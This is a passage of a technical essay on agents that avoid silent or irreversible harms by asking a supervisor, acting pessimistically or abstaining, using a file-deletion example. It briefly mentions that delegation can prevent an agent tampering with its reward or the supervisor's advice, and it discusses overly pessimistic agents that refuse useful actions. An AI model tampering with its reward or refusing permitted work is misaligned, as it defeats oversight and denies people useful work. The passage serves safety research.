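In ten dimensions, any two files are likely to be far apart, so the agent must accept much less similar examples or ask nearly every time. The regret bound would take about 10⁴² rounds to fall to 0.01.

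The full bound on mistakes also includes a logarithmic factor, which is about 14 here. Even if every other constant is 1, this factor raises the regret bound to about 0.14 in one dimension and 7 in ten. A regret of 7 means the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than a thousandth of the supervisor's, so the ten-dimensional bound guarantees almost nothing.

### What the numbers mean for a designer

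At one minute per question, 100,000 questions take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of one person's working time. The ten-dimensional task would take about seven years. Real systems often use far more inputs. The language-model experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues described each question with 138 features, and for that many the formula gives about 975,000 questions in a million rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, and a real task may need far fewer questions, but the theory doesn't show that occasional questions are enough for a complicated task.

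It helps to ask only about actions that can't be undone. If only 1% of the agent's million actions are irreversible, the problem has 10,000 rounds. In one dimension, about 4,000 questions would then keep the regret near 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The designer can also make more actions reversible. If the company keeps deleted files in an archive for a year, most wrong deletions become harms that surface late, but only if somebody misses the file within that year. Similarly, delaying publication gives people time to find secrets before they are released.

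The designer must choose the settings for a planned number of rounds. A longer plan requires a stricter familiarity test and more questions, so total regret can be smaller for a larger *n* even though regret builds up from round to round. An agent that runs past its planned end therefore needs new settings.

### When one action changes what happens next

The model so far compares the agent and the supervisor on the same inputs, so it leaves out an important kind of harm, in which one bad action makes every later round worse. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions determine what they face next, with no resets. In this setting, the agent must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe.

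Regret here is the difference between the reward the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point and the reward the agent earns. If the supervisor would have reached a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take an algorithm that learns to predict the supervisor's actions when it sees every answer, and show it only a random sample of answers. Its mistakes increase, but by a limited factor.
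2. Add the familiarity test, so that each remaining mistake is nearly harmless.
3. Show that any algorithm with a small enough total chance of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor.

The last step needs no change to the algorithm. Here the agent minimises the total amount by which its payoffs fall short of the supervisor's. If that total is at most *R* under every harm that satisfies local generalisation, then in each round the agent's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the supervisor's by at most about *R*. Because the reward in each round is at most 1, the agent loses at most about *nR* from being in worse states, plus *R* from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches.

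Both the reward regret and the number of questions are of order *n* to the power (2*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 2). For a million rounds and one dimension, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and loses about 32,000 units of reward out of a possible million. For ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. The regret for the chance of catastrophe alone is about 0.03 in one dimension. This algorithm therefore asks a third as many questions as the earlier one, but its regret for the chance of catastrophe is about three times as large.

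Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Listing the policies takes too much computation, and the agent has to measure similarity perfectly and observe the full state of the world. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of data so that it doesn't have to learn everything from questions.

### Bayesian agents that delegate

Other researchers had already studied Bayesian agents that ask for help. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds, assigns each a probability and updates those probabilities as it observes more. It asks for help when an action would be safe in some of the worlds it still considers possible but not in others.

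Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the supervisor. The supervisor must be "sane", which means it never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the supervisor might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane supervisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the supervisor.

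This agent can do better than its supervisor. If every action is safe, even a supervisor that chooses at random is sane, and the agent still learns which action is best. Leaving out constants, an agent that plans about a million rounds ahead has an average regret of about 0.03 and delegates about 32 times. But the worst-case bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. With only ten hypotheses, that factor is about 32, which raises the bound on average regret to 1, its maximum.

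The agent also sees its reward, which makes silent harms hard to handle. If deleting a file with no secrets earns the most reward but silently destroys the only copy, a careful records manager would never delete it. The manager then isn't sane by Kosoy's definition, which requires sometimes taking the action with the highest long-term reward. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version, only the supervisor knows the reward, so it can include harms the agent never observes. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, that version requires a better supervisor, one whose most likely choice is always the best action.

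MIRI's *New paper* (2019) reports that, under certain assumptions, delegating to a supervisor also prevents tampering with the agent's reward or the supervisor's advice. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* covers dangers that the supervisor can't remove alone. It requires the supervisor to be sane only in safe states and allows some loss of long-term value in dangerous ones.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent. It considers just enough of the most probable worlds to cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. If the supervisor seems likely to do much better, or if every available policy has a worst-case reward of zero, the agent asks for help. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the supervisor and almost never asks.

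They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause any event that has never happened before. Take any event *E*, such as the deletion of a payroll file. One of the worlds the agent considers is exactly like the real one until *E* happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, no observation can count against that world relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking that world into account and so avoids causing *E*. The probability that this protection fails is at most

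$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where *w_E* is the initial probability of the world in which *E* ends all reward. If *w_E* is one in a million, a failure probability of at most 1% requires β to be 0.99999999.

The agent doesn't need to know that *E* is bad, and the designer doesn't need to describe *E*. This makes the theorem attractive for silent harms, but the agent must be able to work out from its own actions and observations whether *E* has happened. "Somebody deletes a payroll file" meets this condition, but "somebody deletes a needed file" doesn't if nothing in the agent's history distinguishes needed files from others. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of *E*, so once the records manager has deleted one payroll file, it no longer covers deletions of other payroll files by the agent.

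| | Does the agent need to see its reward? | What the supervisor must be like | What the agent achieves | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | No | Follows a fixed policy from a known, limited class | Nearly matches the supervisor, with bounds for any number of rounds | Needs a measure of similarity that tracks harm |
| Kosoy | Yes | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Approaches the best possible reward | Finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions |
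| Cohen and Hutter | Yes | Follows one of the policies the agent considers possible | Eventually does at least as well as the supervisor and probably respects precedent | Impractical to compute, with no bound on how long learning takes |

### Does the supervisor know what is harmful?

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the supervisor's answers, so it behaves the same way whatever the harm is. Its guarantee therefore holds for every harm that satisfies local generalisation, including harms that nobody has listed. This is an advantage over the loss and signal tables, which cover only listed harms.

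But the guarantee only compares the agent with the supervisor. If the records manager doesn't know that contractors rely on certain files, the manager will have them deleted, and the agent will learn to delete them too. Its regret will be zero, and asking more questions will only make it copy the manager more closely. Even a careful supervisor may not be safe enough for a fast system. If each of the manager's decisions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through a million files without one is about 1 in 22,000.

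A designer has to ask how the supervisor knows what is harmful. A supervisor who sees only the same logs and ratings as the agent can't detect the harm either. The supervisor needs another source of information, such as legal training, experience of past accidents or the ability to call the owner of an affected file. Auditing a sample of the supervisor's answers can test this knowledge.

The agents in these models ask what the supervisor would do, not whether their own plan is acceptable. This matters because, as Cohen and Hutter warn, a supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never take those actions. A records manager who is unlikely to destroy an archive by accident when sorting files by hand might still approve a long script that renames folders and then removes apparent duplicates, without noticing that one of these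 files is the only remaining copy. A system that asks people to approve its plans needs supervisors who can recognise danger in unfamiliar plans, not just act safely themselves.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's policy never changes. But somebody who answers 100,000 questions will get tired and make mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the agent acts on about ten wrong answers. It may also store some of them as examples and apply them to similar files.

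### Are similar cases similarly harmful?

The familiarity test works only if similar inputs have similar risks. Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray whose risk jumps just above 3 mm. They argue that a better description of the spots would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, and that the agent only needs a way to find the distance to the nearest earlier case, without knowing this description or the constant *L*. But any program that computes this distance uses some measure of similarity, and the guarantee depends on that measure reflecting differences in harm.

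Two spreadsheets on the shared drive may have the same age, size and folder, but one is a spare copy and the other is the only record of a clinical trial. If the agent's inputs don't include how many copies of each file exist, the distance between the two files is zero, so no value of *L* can account for the difference in risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the supervisor's policies form a simple class and the inputs are well spread out.

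Such an error can invalidate the guarantee. In the one-dimensional example, the agent made about 100 mistakes, each with at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. If each mistake instead has a 1% chance of destroying a file like the clinical trial record, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from at most about 1% to about 63%, but the agent's feedback would look the same.

In practice, a designer would probably use an existing method for detecting unusual inputs, which can miss an irreplaceable file that looks ordinary. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether such methods measure similarity in the way their theorem requires.

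The agent's random questions provide a partial test. When one is about a file the agent considers familiar, the designer can compare the manager's answer with what the agent would have done. If they agree in all 3,000 such cases, the rule of three limits the rate of disagreement to about 0.1%, or 1,000 files in a million. This measures how often the agent would make a mistake, but not how dangerous those mistakes would be.

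To check for this danger, the designer can show the manager pairs of files that the agent treats as nearly identical and ask whether deleting one would be much worse than deleting the other. The pairs should include the most valuable files on the drive, because a random sample may contain none of them. If the manager says one deletion would be much worse, the designer can add the feature that distinguishes the files, such as the number of copies, to the agent's inputs. Each added input makes the measure of similarity more accurate, but it also adds a dimension, so the agent will need to ask more questions.

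## Acting when no signal can be had

Sometimes none of these remedies is available. Suppose nobody on the shared drive answers questions or reports lost files, no detector has known error rates, and the company won't pay for audits. The agent can delete a file or leave it, and it gets no feedback either way. By the two-world argument, no algorithm can learn which action is better. The designer can still ask for an action that is defensible given the worlds the agent can't tell apart, but "defensible" can be defined in more than one way.

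### Three answers for the shared drive

If the agent deletes a share *q* of the files, its expected loss per round is

$$qp + 0.3(1-q).$$

One rule is to minimise the worst-case loss. The loss is highest when *p* is 1, where it equals 0.3 + 0.7*q*. That maximum is lowest when *q* is 0, so under this rule the agent should always leave files alone, and it then never loses more than 0.3 a round.

Another rule is to minimise the worst-case regret. If *p* is 0, the agent should have deleted everything, and its regret per round is 0.3(1 − *q*). If *p* is 1, it should have deleted nothing, and its regret is 0.7*q*. The worst case is smallest when these two regrets are equal, at *q* = 0.3. The agent therefore deletes a random 30% of files, and its regret is at most 0.21 per round, compared with up to 0.3 if it never deletes files and up to 0.7 if it always does.

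Now suppose the designer knows beforehand that *p* is at most 0.2. Deleting then loses at most 0.2 a round and leaving loses 0.3, so the agent should always delete. Both rules give this answer, but they differ when the designer's knowledge is weaker:

| What the designer knows | Share deleted to minimise the worst loss | Share deleted to minimise the worst regret | Worst regret under the second rule |
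|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 0.21 |
| *p* is at most 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 0.12 |
| *p* is at most 0.4 | 0% | 75% | 0.075 |
| *p* is at most 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The agent's experience doesn't change these answers, which are the same before the first deletion and after the millionth. The designer can change the agent's behaviour by choosing another rule or finding a better limit on *p*.

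Neither rule is obviously right. An agent that minimises its worst loss ignores the benefits it gives up, so it leaves every file alone even if *p* is almost certainly small. An agent that minimises its worst regret treats missing a benefit of 0.3 as being as bad as causing 0.3 of harm. It also chooses which files to delete at random, which the owner of a lost file may find hard to accept. The choice between the rules matters less when the harm is more serious. If losing a needed file counted as 100 instead of 1, an agent following the second rule would delete only 0.3% of files.

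### A benchmark that the agent can meet

Ordinary regret compares the agent with somebody who knows *p*, so in a hopeless game it is bound to grow in proportion to *n*. Rustichini's definition from 1999 uses a weaker benchmark. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, states it as follows. Let *x* be the true distribution of outcomes, and write *y* ~ *x* if *y* would produce the same signal frequencies as *x* under every action. A policy π, which may choose at random, then has the value

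$$V(\pi,x)=\max_{y\sim x} L(\pi,y),$$

where *L*(π, *y*) is its expected loss when the distribution is *y*. This is the policy's loss in the worst world that fits the signals. The benchmark is the lowest value any policy can achieve, and Rustichini's regret measures how far the agent's values exceed it.

On the shared drive, every value of *p* is consistent with the blanks, so the benchmark is 0.3 and an agent that always leaves files alone has no regret. In Lattimore's example, a guessing game called "matching pennies in the dark", the learner loses 1 whenever its choice matches a coin it never sees. The benchmark is 1/2, and the learner meets it by choosing at random.

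No finite game is hopeless by this definition, because a learner can always keep the regret to about *n* to the power 2/3. Lattimore also found finite games where the best rate is about *n* to the power 4/7, which none of the four ordinary classes has.

Under the weaker benchmark, an agent can also learn from signals that only partly reveal harm. Suppose a nightly report shows which deleted files had an identical copy elsewhere. Deleting those did no harm, but nobody knows whether anyone needed the others. The game is still hopeless by the ordinary test, because needed and unneeded files without a copy produce the same report. But the agent can learn from the reports what share of deleted files had a copy, and that determines what the benchmark policy does. If 80% had one, *p* is at most 0.2 and the policy deletes. If only half did, *p* could be as high as 0.5 and the policy leaves files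 alone.

Low regret of this kind is a modest achievement, because an agent that leaves every file alone has zero regret on the original drive even if nobody needs any of the files.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

In the two tables, an action's signal depends only on that round's outcome. In many tasks, it also depends on what the agent did earlier, such as whether it switched on a sensor. The usual model for tasks with such lasting effects is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action in some state, earns a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *monitored* Markov decision process adds a separate process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees each reward or a blank.

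The monitor has its own states, and the agent may have to accept a penalty to see a reward. On the shared drive, the monitor could be a colleague who is only sometimes in the office. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that a supervisor's absence doesn't change the task. The agent must still maximise its total reward, including the rewards it can't see.

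*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a task *solvable* if at least one policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. An *unsolvable* task has no such policy, so the agent can never know whether its policy is optimal. Unsolvable tasks correspond to hopeless games in partial monitoring, but researchers in this field use "hopeless" only for the extreme case in which every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function. The shared drive without checks is hopeless in both senses, since any mixture of deleting and leaving is optimal at *p* = 0.3.

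For unsolvable tasks, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the *minimax-optimal policy*. They replace every reward that the agent can never see with the lowest possible reward, then find the best policy for the resulting task. If the agent can see every reward at least sometimes, this is the optimal policy for the original task. On the shared drive without checks, the minimax-optimal policy is to treat every deletion as harmful and leave all files alone, which minimises the worst loss.

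### Hope for what the agent can see, pessimism for the rest

An agent usually doesn't know at the start which rewards it will never see. If it is optimistic, it may keep trying an action whose reward is permanently hidden, and if it is pessimistic, it may give up on an action whose reward it would have seen on the twentieth try. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm separates these two problems.

It starts from an existing method that adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action. For the reward from the environment, the bonus is

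$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where β is a constant and *N* is the number of times the agent has seen the reward for that action in that state. The monitor's charges and the movements between states have their own bonuses. As the agent sees more rewards, the bonus shrinks and the estimate becomes more realistic. But if the reward is permanently hidden, *N* stays at zero and the optimism never fades. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible reward to any action whose reward it has never seen.

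This alone would make the agent give up too early, so the algorithm also runs separate "observe" episodes. In these, the agent ignores the task and looks for rewards it has not yet seen. It favours actions that might still reveal one, using an upper limit on the probability that they will. After *m* tries without seeing the reward, this limit is

$$1-e^{-b/m},$$

where *b* sets the level of confidence. If *b* is 3, the limit is 26% after 10 tries and 3% after 100. For large *m* it is about 3/*m*, the same as the rule of three for audits. An action whose reward never appears therefore becomes less and less attractive to investigate. Observe episodes also become rarer. With the experimental settings, they make up about 1,850 of the first 10,000 episodes but only about 2,300 of the first 100,000.

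The guarantee covers solvable and unsolvable tasks. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value in all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}.$$

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the maximum length of an episode, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The last term, ρ, is the monitor's smallest nonzero probability of revealing a reward. Halving ρ doubles the bound. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable for any algorithm.

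The bound is far too large to plan with. In the experiments γ was 0.99. With that value and ε = 0.1, the formula gives at least 10¹³ steps, but the algorithm needed far fewer.

The main experiment used a small grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose reward the agent could never see. The agent could see the other rewards only when a button was on, which subtracted 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned to reach the chest and avoid the hidden cells, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. Directed-E², the best earlier algorithm, kept visiting the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates of their reward. When the new algorithm was given the monitor's workings in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps. Across 48 other benchmarks, it outperformed Directed-E² on 43 and roughly matched it on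 five.

In further tests, the agent ran without parts of the algorithm. Without pessimism, it never stopped visiting the hidden cells. Without observe episodes, it succeeded when the monitor always revealed the visible rewards but failed when the monitor revealed them 5% of the time.

The hidden cells in these experiments really were as bad as the snake, so the experiments don't test whether pessimism is wise. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an agent that can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see. The agent takes the gold bars, even if the thing on the left is a treasure chest.

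### Abstaining without a supervisor

Many systems have a default that is known to be safe, such as doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study when an agent that has such a default but no supervisor to ask can learn to do better than always choosing the default. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input and either *abstains*, taking the default for a reward of 0, or *commits*, following a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1, but it can be negative by any amount.

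They assume that committing is good for one fully familiar input and that the reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. An input's distance from the familiar one measures how unfamiliar it is. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward after committing, so the harm isn't silent, but learning can still fail in two ways.

First, many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, that one try can have infinite expected regret. Second, caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose *T* is 10,000, *L* is 1 and every input is at distance 10,000. In one world, committing always earns 1, so an agent that never commits misses out on 10,000. In another, a single commitment loses 9,999. The agent can't tell these worlds apart before it first commits,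 so every algorithm has an expected regret of about 5,000 or more in at least one of them. This proof makes the inputs more unfamiliar as *T* grows, but the agent can learn if their distribution stays fixed.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does this by limiting where it experiments. It draws a *trusted region* of radius ln *T* around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. Its average regret then falls towards zero, although slowly. With *k* input dimensions, and leaving out constants, the bound on total regret is

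$$T^{\frac{k+1}{k+2}}(\ln T)^{k+1} + T\cdot P(\text{distance} \geq \ln T).$$

With a million rounds and one dimension, the first term alone is about 1.9 million. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most a million, so the guarantee becomes useful only after tens of millions of rounds.

If the harm were silent, the rewards would never show that committing was harmful, and the agent would keep committing throughout the trusted region. Only the assumptions would still help. Suppose a designer knows that people need at most 5% of files that are ten or more years old, and that this share rises by at most 5 percentage points for each year below ten. People then need less than 30% of files older than five years, so the agent can delete all the files in that group and leave the rest alone. The agent can follow this rule without feedback, but feedback would not reveal an error in the designer's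 figures.

### Choosing when the values are uncertain

The same problem arises when the agent knows what happened but not how much people mind. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all the reward functions that fit the available feedback, which they call the *feasible set*. They explain that most existing methods pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. Their alternative is to choose the option *x* that minimises

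$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\,\mathrm{loss}(r,x),$$

where 𝓡 is the feasible set. When the task is to choose a policy, the loss is the difference in return between the best policy for *r* and the chosen one. This is the rule of minimising the worst regret, so it can give a different answer from Kazemipour and colleagues' rule.

In an earlier example, two sets of values fitted a rater's comparisons equally well. Deleting a needed file is worth −1 under the first set and −0.2 under the second, while leaving a file is worth −0.3 under both. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and the agent can tell which files people need. It should delete all the unneeded files, because that is better under both sets. For a needed file, deleting has a regret of 0.7 under the first set, and leaving has a regret of 0.1 under the second. The agent minimizes its worst-case average regret by deleting one needed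 file in eight, which gives a regret of 0.0875 per needed file.

Lazzati and Metelli use the lowest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task. A designer can use this measure to compare possible sources of information. In the shared drive example, it is 0.21 when the designer knows nothing, and proof that *p* is at most 0.5 lowers it to 0.12.

Lazzati and Metelli's experiment estimates how strongly a simulated person prefers one driving policy to another. The true difference was 0.39, but six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. That range includes negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy the person prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. They acknowledge that some problems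 have no robust solution with an acceptable error, and the designer then needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

### Does pessimism rule out too much?

The main objection to pessimism is that it rules out every useful action that might be harmful. Almost any action could have some unseen bad effect, so a consistently pessimistic agent may do nothing, which can also cause harm. For example, leaving a file on the drive might expose a secret. If that could be as bad as deleting the file, minimising the worst loss favours neither action. Pessimism is a clear guide only when the designer knows that at least one option is safe enough.

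#### Outside knowledge

One reply is that designers can often rule out the worst worlds. An agent that minimises its worst loss can still delete everything if it knows that *p* is at most 0.2. But it is risky to base that limit on the agent's own generalisations.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* reports both outcomes. A simulated robot waters plants in a room but sees its rewards only in the left half. The task is formally unsolvable, because the right half could have different rewards. A neural network trained to predict rewards using data from the left half still led the robot to water plants properly in both halves. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a reward of -1. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it watered them about as often as the other plants and never saw the penalty.

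In a later experiment, the researchers trained 500 reward models and made the robot more cautious where they disagreed. The most cautious version, which planned for the worst of ten randomly drawn models, watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot and watered standard plants slightly more. In this experiment, the robot had seen the penalty for watering cacti in the left half, so it had some evidence that unusual plants could be different. The method also can't help where all the models make the same mistake. A designer should therefore prefer a limit based on independent evidence, such as an audit of a similar drive.

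#### Limits on scale

A designer can also allow a risky action but limit how often the agent takes it. If the agent may delete only 100 of 10,000 files, its loss is at most 70 higher than if it left every file alone, compared with at most 7,000 higher if it deletes them all. If nobody needs any of the files, the limit gives up a benefit of 2,970.

A pessimistic agent can still act if the designer accepts a fixed amount of harm, called a harm budget. With a budget of 0.05 and no knowledge of *p*, for example, the agent can delete a random 5% of files and stay within the budget on average, even if people need every file.

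But the designer can't treat the first 100 deletions as a trial and raise the limit if no harm shows up. A trial works for harms that surface late, because the designer can wait for them. Here, 100 harmful deletions produce the same blank feedback as 100 harmless ones, so only new outside evidence can justify a higher limit.

#### Reversible actions

The designer can sometimes replace the risky action with one that people can undo. Suppose the agent archives files as described earlier but can't see whether anybody uses the links. Each archived file incurs a loss of 0.1, plus another 0.3 for the inconvenience if somebody needs it. If the agent archives every file, its worst regret is 0.1 per round, less than half the 0.21 for the best mixture of deleting and leaving.

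An agent that minimises its worst-case loss would still leave files alone, because archiving could lose 0.4. If restoring a file caused an inconvenience of only 0.1, archiving would lose at most 0.2 and even this agent would choose it. The designer can therefore answer the objection by making actions easier to undo, even if the agent learns nothing about *p*.

The person affected still has to know there is something to undo. If the agent archived files without leaving links, people would again assume they had mislaid them. Nobody would restore a needed file, so archiving it would do as much harm as deleting it.
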